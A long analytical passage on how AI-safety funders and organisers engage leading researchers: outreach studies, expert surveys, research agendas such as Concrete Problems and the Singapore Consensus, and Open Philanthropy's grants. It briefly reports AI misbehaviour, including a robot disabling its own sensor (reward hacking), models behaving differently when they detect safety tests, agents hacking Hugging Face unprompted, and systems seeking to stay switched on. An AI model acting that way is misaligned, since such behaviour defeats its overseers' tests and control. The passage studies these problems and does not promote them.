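Only 12 of the 82 people (15%) who answered Gates's follow-up said the interview had led them to do anything new in their work. The question did not distinguish between reading a paper and starting a project, so the share who changed their research plans was probably lower.

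Interest expressed during the call was a poor guide to who would act. None of the 13 people who had said they might be interested in alignment research later reported a new action. The 12 people who did report one had all either turned the idea down or given no clear answer. The sample is too small to show that interest makes action less likely, but an organiser should not count expressions of interest as results.

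Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or need a specific research question or some incentive. Most people who were not interested had other priorities or thought they were the wrong people for the job. Some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems, which an organiser can now supply much more easily than in 2022.

Marius Hobbhahn had a similar experience as a student in Tübingen, Germany, where he had between 100 and 200 conversations, counting short chats, talks and poster sessions. Most were with doctoral students. People were more open than he had expected and often agreed that the problem was serious, but they rarely changed what they did. Hobbhahn blamed this largely on incentives. Young academics needed publications and citations, and they knew that other academics might not take safety research seriously.

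Suggesting a concrete option close to the person's current work helped most. He suggested reward design to reinforcement learning researchers and interpretability to people who worked on neural networks. He sent papers because academics tended not to take blog posts seriously. He opened with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of controlling a system that nobody understands, and in many conversations extinction came up only after half an hour. He also stopped trying to convince people and only explained why some researchers worry, which made him more willing to listen to criticism.

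This advice is sensible, and much of it matches what Gates's participants said they wanted. But Hobbhahn did not compare methods systematically. He wrote that his conversations had become easier over the years, and thought this might be because AI had improved, he had become more senior, or his explanations had got better.

Senior people may also respond differently. The postdoctoral researchers and professors Hobbhahn met were the quickest to dismiss the problem. He suggested this was because their status depended on their existing field, they had seen many waves of hype, and they had much more experience than he did. In Gates's interviews, by contrast, participants who accepted the arguments had higher h-indexes on average. Hobbhahn and Gates each spoke to only a few senior people. It may also be easier for a professor to brush off a student at a poster than an interviewer after agreeing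 to an hour's discussion.

Concrete suggestions make it easy for researchers to relabel their work, describing what they would have done anyway as safety research to get money or credit. Many of the people Hobbhahn met were more interested in reframing their topic than in changing it, and Hobbhahn admitted to having done the same. An organiser can check for this by asking what the researcher would do differently next month. A researcher who would only write a new introduction to the same paper hasn't changed their research plan.

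In a later review of the post, Hobbhahn guessed that "probably still less than 1 in 10" people meaningfully changed their actions. By then he was talking mainly to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so this is not an estimate for academics. He had written only that academics rarely changed their actions. If the rate for researchers were one in ten, an organiser would need about ten hours of conversation for each person who acted. That time would be well worth it if a professor started a new project, but hardly worthwhile if someone only read one more paper.

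### Does knowing the arguments make researchers worry?

If researchers are unconcerned because they have never heard the arguments, explaining them should help. Severin Field examined this in a survey of 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Participants rated their familiarity with several AI safety terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Gates's shutdown argument is a specific case of this idea. About 63% of participants had at most heard of the term, and only 21% knew it fairly well or well.

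People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23) or that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI (−0.30), though both correlations were weak. Familiarity with the term was almost unrelated (0.09) to agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. About 77% of participants agreed that they should, and 43% thought the risks were overstated, so at least a fifth believed both.

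Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The correlations don't establish this, because worry could also lead to familiarity. Someone who starts to worry about AI has a reason to read about it and learn the terms. Field's sample also included ten safety researchers, who know the terms and are worried. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Even a few such people could produce much of a weak correlation.

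The same survey included an experiment, which is better suited to showing cause and effect. Participants read one of four randomly assigned passages: Russell on alignment, a dramatic near-future scenario, an older warning about technology in general, or a news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no significant effect from any passage. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, much less than a proper course in the concepts.

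A public event at Harvard in 2026 produced larger changes, though mostly among newcomers. Nate Soares of MIRI gave a 13-minute talk on why advanced AI might kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) and could match responses from 89 of the roughly 180 people present. These respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, if AI companies went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%.

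| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Did not change it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Attendees rated their own familiarity with the arguments about risk, so "expert level" does not mean expertise in machine learning. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already thought the risk should be a global priority. They answered immediately after the talk, while it was fresh, and some may have felt pressure to agree. Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study.

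The pattern still makes sense, because people who already know an argument have less to learn from hearing it again. A public lecture may be a good way to reach students, but a leading researcher who has rejected the usual arguments probably needs a new argument or new evidence.

### What moved Bengio and Hinton

Bengio and Hinton say they got new evidence. Bengio gives a detailed account in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book about keeping control of advanced AI. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good course, because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away.

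When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 then showed clear progress on reasoning, probably without any fundamental change in design. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. As his concern grew, he started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Time reported that it took him all winter and much of the spring to adjust.

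Better AI systems changed Bengio's research plans after a book by one of the most respected people in the field had not. The book may still have mattered, because Bengio already knew why loss of control might be a problem and could see the implications when his estimated timeline changed. He wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the subject for about a decade. He also credited Hinton with explaining why digital systems would surpass human abilities, and thanked David Krueger, among others, for help with his account.

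Hinton also attributed his change of mind to what AI systems could do. He told Ben Lazarus of the Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat of extinction until PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny, which he said "shocked" him. In a talk described in the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, he gave the further reason that copies of a digital system can share what they learn, while people can share knowledge only slowly, through language. According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying in an interview, "I have suddenly switched my views."

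Fortune also reported that Hinton had left Google specifically to speak about the dangers. He later corrected this in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, saying that he had several reasons for leaving. He was 75 and wanted to retire, but he also wanted to talk about the risks. In the University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows*, he said that the Nobel Prize would help with this: "It will make people take me more seriously."

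Both men gave these explanations after they had changed their minds, and people probably remember a startling machine more easily than a conversation that prepared them for it. Still, AI progress seems to have determined when they changed their minds, and earlier arguments seem to have influenced their conclusions, at least in Bengio's case. A funder can therefore have a short technical explanation ready and ask for a call soon after a striking result or accident.

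### Prominent researchers who remain unconvinced

AI progress alone doesn't persuade everyone. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Hinton. He has seen the same systems and still isn't worried "at all" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing them. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He thought the agents had done what people asked, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Park Ji-eun (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, reported further reasons he gave at a meeting in Seoul that October. LeCun said that today's AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and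 software, and is not clever enough to control people. He also argued that AI improves gradually in many areas, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over.

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who moved from Berkeley to the French institute Inria, has similar views. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he called superintelligence a science-fiction term. He summarised Hinton's case as the belief that we understand the brain, can reproduce it in silicon, and can then combine what many copies learn. He said none of these steps was credible. He too blamed the Hugging Face incident on bad engineering, and said chemical engineers would never allow explosions to see how bad they could get.

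Jordan can set out the argument he rejects, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain his position. One real disagreement is whether copying and sharing will take AI far beyond human abilities, and another introductory talk is unlikely to settle that. The engineering explanation is less of a disagreement than it seems. An agent that follows its instructions in a way its developers did not want is close to what Gates's goal argument describes, and accidents that good design would prevent can still happen if companies design badly. LeCun's point about gradual progress is a better answer to stories of a sudden takeover than to the worry that companies will keep giving more control to systems they don't understand.

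Sceptics also object to the people who warn about extinction and the publicity these warnings get. LeCun called effective altruism "super toxic" and thinks talk of extinction is destructive for the public and the AI industry. He runs an AI company, AMI Labs, so he has an interest in the industry's reputation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is much more worried than LeCun about AI in general. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argues that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks, but that constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse.

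A funder may therefore be able to get input from these researchers without persuading them that AI might kill everyone. LeCun and Jordan both think that developers should contain and test agents more carefully, so either could critique a plan for better sandboxes. LeCun might still refuse a funder with ties to effective altruism. Jordan may be easier to approach through technical work. He dismissed Hinton's warnings but said that Bengio was "a little different" because Bengio works directly on safety.

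## Drafting research priorities together

A funder that consults researchers one at a time gets separate and often conflicting opinions. Before the funder can publish a research agenda, someone has to choose the problems, describe them and decide how to handle disagreements. A few researchers can do this themselves, a small staff can write a draft for senior people to correct, or organisers can put the same questions to a large panel several times.

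| Who does the drafting | What a leading researcher does | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| A few researchers | Chooses the problems and writes the text | A short list with detailed suggestions, reflecting the authors' own views |
| A small staff | Reads a draft and comments on it | A long list that many people can accept |
| The organisers of a questionnaire | Answers the same questions in several rounds | Ratings, and a measure of how far people agree |

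### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the best-known agenda by a small group, came out in June 2016. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote it with John Schulman of OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. They were not the most eminent people in the field, and Steinhardt had been a doctoral student the year before, but they knew the newest methods first-hand. Some of them had trained speech recognition systems and seen them make highly confident mistakes.

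*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot can clean faster by knocking over a vase, it may do so (negative side effects). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking). It should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and it can't ask someone about every object (scalable oversight). It should experiment with ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

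Reward hacking is the everyday version of Karnofsky's example of a system that tampers with its reward sensor. Amodei and colleagues thought that people could discuss accidents without mentioning superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. A researcher who thought superintelligence was nonsense could still work on all five problems. Amodei and colleagues expected these problems to become more important as AI systems became more capable and autonomous.

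The paper also gave researchers somewhere to start. It reviewed the large literatures on safe exploration and distributional shift. For side effects, where there was less to review, it suggested several approaches and explained their flaws. A designer can't list every object the robot mustn't break, so one idea is to penalise any change to the room. But then the robot would also have a reason to stop people from moving things. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Even "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may cause damage. For distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues proposed building a speech recogniser that could estimate its own reliability on noisy or accented speech, which a doctoral student could have begun immediately.

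Amodei explained this approach a year later, according to the blog post *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). He wanted safety work to be valuable as ordinary machine learning research even if one ignored the long term, because experiments could then show whether it was succeeding. When the blogger asked why anyone should do such work for altruistic reasons if companies also needed it, Amodei answered that companies would do too little of it because most of the benefit would come later. He also said there were many more promising directions than researchers, so what people worked on depended heavily on what interested them. If he is right, an interesting agenda can affect what researchers choose to work on.

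The approach can miss problems that appear only in more capable systems. None of the five is about models recognising safety tests and behaving differently during them, which has since made some tests of leading models unreliable.

All four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In a short post with the same title, Karnofsky (2016) described them as friends as well as advisers, and recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know what research the funder would be most excited to support. Applicants could therefore see what kind of proposal was likely to succeed.

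### The paper's influence and its successor

It is hard to say how much research the paper caused, but its vocabulary has lasted. In 2025, the *Expert Survey* on AI reliability and security still used "scalable oversight" in the name of one of its 20 research categories.

Early follow-up work also addressed the same difficulty. By 2017 Amodei had moved to OpenAI, where his group trained systems by asking people which of two short video clips looked better. A model learned to predict these choices, so people had to compare clips only when its predictions were most uncertain. But Amodei was an author following his own agenda, which is much easier than getting other people to follow it.

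Schulman and Steinhardt helped write a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). Well-informed readers had given Dan Hendrycks opposite advice on this paper. It covers four areas: robustness (coping with attacks and very unusual events), monitoring (detecting misuse and hidden faults), alignment, and external safety (using machine learning to reduce outside dangers such as cyberattacks).

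The 2021 paper covers deliberate harm as well as accidents. For example, an attacker might secretly train a building's face recognition system to admit anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. Hendrycks and colleagues also discussed commercial pressure, blaming competition for the unsafe design of Boeing's 737 MAX planes, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. A small group's agenda can become dated within a few years, but a small group can also replace it without consulting a hundred people.

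### The Singapore Consensus

The *Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) involved many more people. An eight-member planning committee, including Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark, prepared a consultation draft. The draft combined proposals from the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, with at least 13 other sets of priorities, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

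The organisers sent the draft to everyone taking part in a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended, including AI company staff, academics and officials from government safety institutes. They commented in writing and in person, and the draft went through several revisions. Five writing coordinators, two from a Singapore government agency, were responsible for the text. Participants used some technical terms in incompatible ways, so the writers added a glossary and said they did not think their definitions were better than anyone else's.

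The finished document divided technical safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems once they are in use. It left out policy research. It also identified work that rivals could share without harming their own interests, such as methods for evaluating risks, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Including people from competing companies and countries helps with this, because six American researchers could only have guessed what a Chinese laboratory would be willing to share.

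A second conference took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition came out in July. The committee, now called a steering committee, had 14 members. All eight from the previous year stayed, and newcomers included Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev led the writing, with support from four other coordinators. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part.

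The writers updated the 2025 text, sent it to the steering committee and all participants, and revised it through several rounds of written and spoken comments. The organisers had credited the committee with the first draft in 2025, but in 2026 they described its members as receiving a draft, like the other participants. The 2026 role is probably more realistic for someone as busy as Bengio. A funder could copy this arrangement by paying two or three capable writers and asking senior researchers only for corrections.

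The consultation produced, or at least coincided with, some substantive changes. Research on how society can withstand AI failures and misuse, a subsection in 2025, became a fourth main area in 2026 because incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. The new edition also gave more attention to models that anyone can download and alter, and to models that behave differently when they detect a test. A companion document set out ten principles for managing AI agents. The published account does not show which of these changes came from the writers and which from the participants.

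### The *International AI Safety Report*

The *International AI Safety Report* uses a similar division of labour but gives the writers more explicit authority. Governments asked for it at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The first edition (Bengio, 2025) lists an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

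More than 30 people wrote the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Specialists from outside the team read early drafts on their subjects. The writers then combined the chapters and sent the whole draft to the government-nominated panel, 24 senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The senior advisers included Hinton, Russell and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Eighteen companies sent reviewers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

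The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". They jointly had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or any other individual writer or adviser.

This arrangement lets the writers state a conclusion that a company or government dislikes. It also means nobody can quote a passage as Hinton's opinion just because his name is at the front. The Singapore writers looked for points on which most participants agreed, so a contributor's name there is somewhat better evidence of agreement, though not with every sentence. The *International AI Safety Report* summarises evidence for policymakers and makes no specific policy recommendations, whereas the Singapore document is meant to guide research.

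### Lists without rankings

A funder with $10 million would find it hard to choose a project from the Singapore Consensus. The 2026 edition has a guide for policymakers that lists several urgent lines of research under each of seven subjects, from cyberattacks to mental health. The guide does not rank the subjects or suggest how to divide money between them. Some items are also very broad. For example, the call to keep developing tests that remain informative about the most advanced systems could justify funding almost anyone who designs tests.

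This vagueness comes partly from the need for agreement, since everyone can support an unranked list that includes their own subject. Hendrycks's readers couldn't agree even about a much shorter list. A hundred people from competing companies and countries would be even less likely to agree on an order, and those whose subject came last might withdraw their names.

The *Expert Survey* tried to rank research directions, which it pointed out that overviews such as the Singapore Consensus don't do. The organisers first refined a list of 105 research areas with about 15 experts. Researchers then rated the areas they knew, from 1 to 5, on whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage) and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The organisers multiplied the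 two average scores.

With only 53 participants, a single answer could change the ranking. The top area, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, got an average of 5.00 for importance from three people and 4.25 for tractability from four, which multiplied to a score of 21.25. If one of those three had answered 4 instead of 5, the score would have been 19.8 and the area would have ranked third. Oversight of AI agents came fourth with 19.7, but nine people rated it, so its position is more reliable than the top area's.

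The organisers had mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area. These people understood their subjects, but their ratings were a poor guide to whether one subject deserved more money than another. Of the 53 participants, 52 rated at least one area as both important and tractable. The organisers called this a strong signal for funders, but researchers were unlikely to rate their own field as unimportant or intractable.

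A funder could get a more useful answer by asking researchers to divide an imaginary $10 million among ten problems, including some outside their specialism. They would have to give less to one problem to give more to another. The funder should report how widely the answers vary, because an average can hide a split between people who would spend everything on a problem and people who would spend nothing on it.

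### The Delphi study of 2026

Organisers use the Delphi method to compare experts' judgements without letting the most famous members sway the rest. Panel members answer a questionnaire separately. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons for them, without names, and each member can revise their answers. After one or more further rounds, some differences usually remain. MIT Sloan describes the aim as finding clearer areas of agreement and disagreement.

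Hiding names makes sense, given how much a famous name can sway reviewers. Repeating the questions also helps people correct misunderstandings. Two experts may seem to disagree about how dangerous something is when they have only read its definition differently.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to 24 kinds of risk, with 272 panellists from 37 countries. For each risk they said they knew about, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Panellists did this twice, first assuming that the world carries on as usual and then assuming sensible, cost-effective precautions. They also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it.

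The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the later rounds, panellists saw charts of the answers and other people's comments, in some cases with an AI-written summary. The organisers filled in each person's earlier answers to save time. This probably reduced drop-out, but it also made it easy to keep an answer without reconsidering it. 214 people (79%) completed every round.

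Saeri and colleagues recruited panellists in four ways: emails to people in their database, nominations by other participants, a public self-nomination form, and approaches through professional networks. They tracked only the first two, through which they invited 826 people and recruited 163, a response rate of 20%. The other 109 or so panellists (40%) came through the form or the networks, and no response rate can be calculated for them. Volunteers may well be more worried than average.

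The account of the methods mentions no payment. The paper has 188 authors, only five of them from the core research team, and many of the others were panellists. Co-authorship costs an organiser almost nothing to offer, and it may have helped to keep panellists through three rounds because academics need publications. It would matter less to a professor who already has hundreds of papers.

Almost all the panellists already worked on the subject. To qualify, they needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. All but three of the 272 had the two years of experience, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. The panel included lawyers, policy advisers and consultants as well as technical researchers. Bengio, Hinton and Russell are not among the named participants, though some panellists chose to remain anonymous.

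A funder that wants leading machine learning researchers may not get them from a large panel of "AI experts". Such a panel can consist mainly of risk specialists, because they have the strongest reason to answer three questionnaires about risk. Commenting once on a draft is easier, which may partly explain why the Singapore organisers attracted more of the field's best-known people. An organiser who wants both groups should set a minimum number of leading researchers in advance and report their answers separately.

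### What the ratings can and cannot decide

The top risks in Saeri and colleagues' ranking are nearly tied. On a five-point scale, dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all had an average severity of 3.49. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. When panellists chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, at most 27% of them picked any one risk.

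The panel on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if the world carries on as usual. Even with sensible precautions, it gave every risk more than a 5% chance. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. Panellists also rated only the risks they claimed to know, and may have been especially worried about those. Environmental harm stayed above 10% even with precautions, but only 34 people had listed it as an area of expertise.

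The study also ranked dangers, not research topics, and the panel did not rate how easily anyone could reduce each risk. A funder can't conclude from a high score that more research would help, since the best response to some dangers may be a law or better laboratory security. Saeri and colleagues suggested a separate Delphi study on which measures would work.

The results came out about seven months after the last round. In that time, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed much stronger hacking abilities than earlier models. The 2026 Singapore edition treated this as a reason for new research on cyber defence. That edition came out about two months after the conference. Speed matters more for a list of urgent problems than for a study of how far experts agree.

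### Famous names and the power of drafters

A leading researcher whose name is on a document may have written it, argued over every page or only answered one email. *Concrete Problems* had only six authors, so their involvement is clear. The *International AI Safety Report* runs to about 150 pages before its references, and its description of the process doesn't include how much each senior adviser read or what changes they asked for.

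Small errors suggest that a long list of contributors doesn't guarantee close reading. The 2026 Singapore edition cites a paper on safety research that rival countries could share, and three times dates it to 2005 instead of 2025. The paper's first author, Ben Bucknall, is one of the contributors. The error is harmless, but it went uncorrected through several rounds of comments from more than 100 people.

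The people who write the first draft also decide what everyone else discusses. A busy reviewer will correct a wrong sentence about their own subject but is less likely to notice that a whole subject is missing. After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second *International AI Safety Report* to risks from the most advanced systems and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts as separate topics. They explained this openly, and their wish to avoid duplicating other assessments was reasonable. Still, a senior adviser who received the combined draft would have found it hard to restore a dropped topic.

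Anonymous rounds don't remove this power, because someone has to write the questions. Saeri and colleagues included the welfare of AI systems among their 24 risks, but their scale of harms had no place for harm to an AI system. Panellists interpreted the questions about this risk in different ways, and the team left the results for it out of the main charts. The team also raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing the questionnaire on six people. Both episodes show the value of a trial run, and of asking some testers what is missing as well as what is unclear.

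The same people also tend to do the drafting. Casper coordinated writing for the first Singapore document, was a lead writer of the second, belonged to the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* and is a listed author of the Delphi study. Bengio chaired the report, Russell was one of its senior advisers, and the two of them sat on both Singapore committees. The first Singapore draft was partly a summary of the report. This overlap is natural in a small field, and these people may have been the best available, but a funder that finds the same problem in all of these documents has fewer independent opinions than it might think.

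As a precaution, the organiser can ask each leading researcher to name the three problems they would fund, and only then send them a draft. This takes a few minutes, and the organiser can later check which of their suggestions made it into the text. The organiser can also publish a short record of the main comments, with names removed if necessary, and the writers' reasons for rejecting some of them. With the contributors' permission, the final document can state beside each name whether that person wrote a section, reviewed one or only attended the meeting.

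## Keeping a lasting connection: advisers, panels, fellowships and workshops

An organiser who approaches a leading researcher with a single request has to find the person, get a reply and explain the background, then start again for the next request. A standing arrangement spreads that work over several years and leaves more time for explanation. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) told an audience that Open Philanthropy's research interests were a little unusual and hard to communicate. His team therefore preferred "relationship-based grants", in which staff talked at length with professors and students to work out which projects made sense.

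A lasting connection also lets a funder see what researchers do after they agree that a problem is serious. Gates and Hobbhahn both found that most do nothing new. But people who work together for years come to depend on one another. The researcher may need the funder's money, and the funder may stop hearing objections.

Some arrangements take much more of a leading researcher's time than others. A workshop takes a day or two, and a review panel takes perhaps a few days of reading and arguing about applications. A technical adviser answers questions for years. A doctoral fellowship may require only that a professor supervise a student whom someone else pays.

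### The 2015 grant competition

After the Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute issued a request for proposals on keeping AI systems robust and beneficial. A review panel judged the applications in two rounds, and 37 projects received funding. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy reviewed the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), a year and a half into the projects.

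Open Philanthropy contributed mainly to get a say in the process. Near the end of the first round, its staff raised the possibility of a grant, and they could then comment on which proposals should advance. Open Philanthropy completed the grant well after the competition had ended, so it had some influence before it paid anything.

Dario Amodei, one of the funder's advisers, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals, and 10 of them advanced to the second round. The staff believed, but were not certain, that these ten would have dropped out without him. The panel funded four of the ten and rejected four. The other two were either rejected or withdrawn before the panel considered them.

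The staff took the four successes as a sign that Amodei's presence had helped. That is reasonable, but the successes show only that the panel came to like some proposals it might otherwise have dropped, not that the research was good. The staff had no confident view of what those four projects would achieve.

Howie Lempel, who handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, did a lot of routine work, including helping to draw up the final budgets of about ten projects and passing on concerns that the technical advisers had heard from applicants. Some applicants were confused about indirect costs, the part of a grant that a university keeps for overheads. Others disliked the make-up of the panel or the decision to fund more projects with smaller grants. Applicants probably found it easier to complain to fellow researchers than to the people who controlled the money, which is one advantage of having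 advisers from the field.

### What the competition achieved

By April 2017, the Future of Life Institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the competition and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. The money clearly reached active researchers, but some of the papers might have been published without it, and taking part in a workshop is a small result.

Open Philanthropy also tried to work out what its money had added. About eight of the 37 projects were below the cut-off when it decided to contribute. If its grant paid for those eight, they cost about $148,000 each, but the institute might have funded some of them anyway by giving the others less. First-year reports suggested that six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that the competition had made safety research look more legitimate, but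 that their grant had probably added little to this, since the competition would have gone ahead without it.

Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money, but he was less confident that it had been worth the substantial time he spent on it. For a funder with few staff, staff time may be a more important concern than money.

The staff also sorted the projects by how useful they looked. Daniel Dewey thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition, and promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. Six concerned policy and strategy. Eight went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who might well have done similar work anyway, and two went to a rationality training centre and its summer programme. By the funder's own standards, about a third of the grants (13 of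 37) looked like clear additions to technical research or field-building (deliberate work to increase the number and quality of people in a field). Dewey had low confidence in these ratings, and he had helped to run the competition.

Stuart Russell's influence on the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of American research, was a less expected result. Hector Munoz-Avila, an NSF programme director, contacted Russell, partly because of the 2015 open letter. Russell then argued that an NSF call for research on systems that monitor and assess themselves should include language similar to the competition's. The staff concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence on public calls than they had expected.

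This is only one case, but it is direct evidence that a leading researcher can affect what a public funder asks for, which the studies of peer review could not provide. It is weaker evidence for grant competitions, because the staff did not know whether the contact had anything to do with the competition, and the letter may fully explain why the competition happened.

### Relabelling

The competition made Open Philanthropy somewhat more concerned that some proposals would "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" while the researchers carried on with work they would have done anyway. Open Philanthropy mostly avoided naming projects, to protect people's reputations, so outsiders can't tell how common this was.

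Suppose a professor already studies why image recognition fails on blurred photographs. The professor could add a paragraph about advanced AI to a proposal and win a safety grant without changing the research. The resulting papers might be excellent, and some might help with safety. But if another funder would have paid for them, the grant has mainly freed that funder's money for something else. The safety funder may also overestimate the size of the AI safety field.

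A review panel can easily miss this. Its members see a written plan, and a good researcher can write a convincing one for work that is already half finished. They can judge whether the plan is sound, but they rarely know what the applicant would do without the grant.

Small grants may have made the problem worse in 2015. Many of the projects lasted three years with an average budget of about $60,000 a year, which the staff thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. A professor can hardly start a new line of research with that amount, but can easily add it to the funding for an existing one. This explanation is a guess, because Open Philanthropy said it was surprised by the low budgets but didn't link them to relabelling.

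The institute also issued most of the multi-year grants as a series of one-year grants because of how its own funding worked. This made it harder for grantees to plan hiring and get their universities' approval. A professor who can't promise a student three years of pay has another reason to stick with existing projects.

### Technical advisers and their conflicts of interest

Advisers stay on after a competition ends and its panel stops work. Open Philanthropy's advisers took part in the MIRI review, and one of them represented Open Philanthropy on the 2015 panel. They and other researchers also suggested topics for its doctoral fellowship. Advisers receive a long series of fairly small requests from people who already understand the background, and the funder gets quick answers from people it trusts. The main drawback is less independence, because the staff naturally choose advisers whose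 reasoning they find convincing.

Karnofsky's 2016 worry about an echo chamber was partly about these advisers. The fellowship's list of research topics suggests he was right to worry. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that most of the topics cited too many recent papers, deep learning papers and "papers by authors we have talked to". It warned applicants not to treat the list as a literature review, but students hoping for a fellowship had good reason to read those papers first.

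Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem. The competition money helped pay for a 2016 workshop run by Jacob Steinhardt, another adviser, and the staff later judged that the workshop had been good for the field. They disclosed the connection, and the sums were presumably small.

The sums soon became much larger. Karnofsky writes in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that the funder recommended about $40 million in grants on AI risk in 2017. About three-quarters of that, $30 million, was a single grant to OpenAI, which by then employed Amodei, one of the funder's advisers. Another $6.5 million went to a Berkeley group, MIRI and a laboratory at Stanford, where the funder also had an adviser.

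None of this shows that an adviser influenced a decision. Dewey described the OpenAI grant as an active partnership in which the two organisations would pool their talents, which is a reason for a large grant regardless of who worked there. Good researchers were also scarce, so a funder that excluded every organisation employing one of its advisers would have had few left to support. But outsiders can't easily judge such a grant when the people best qualified to criticise it work for the recipient.

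Advisers may also start their own organisations. Within about five years of the MIRI review, all four people who had advised Open Philanthropy on whom to fund were leading or helping to lead groups that did alignment research. Amodei and Christopher Olah co-founded Anthropic, Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, and Steinhardt set up a laboratory at Berkeley.

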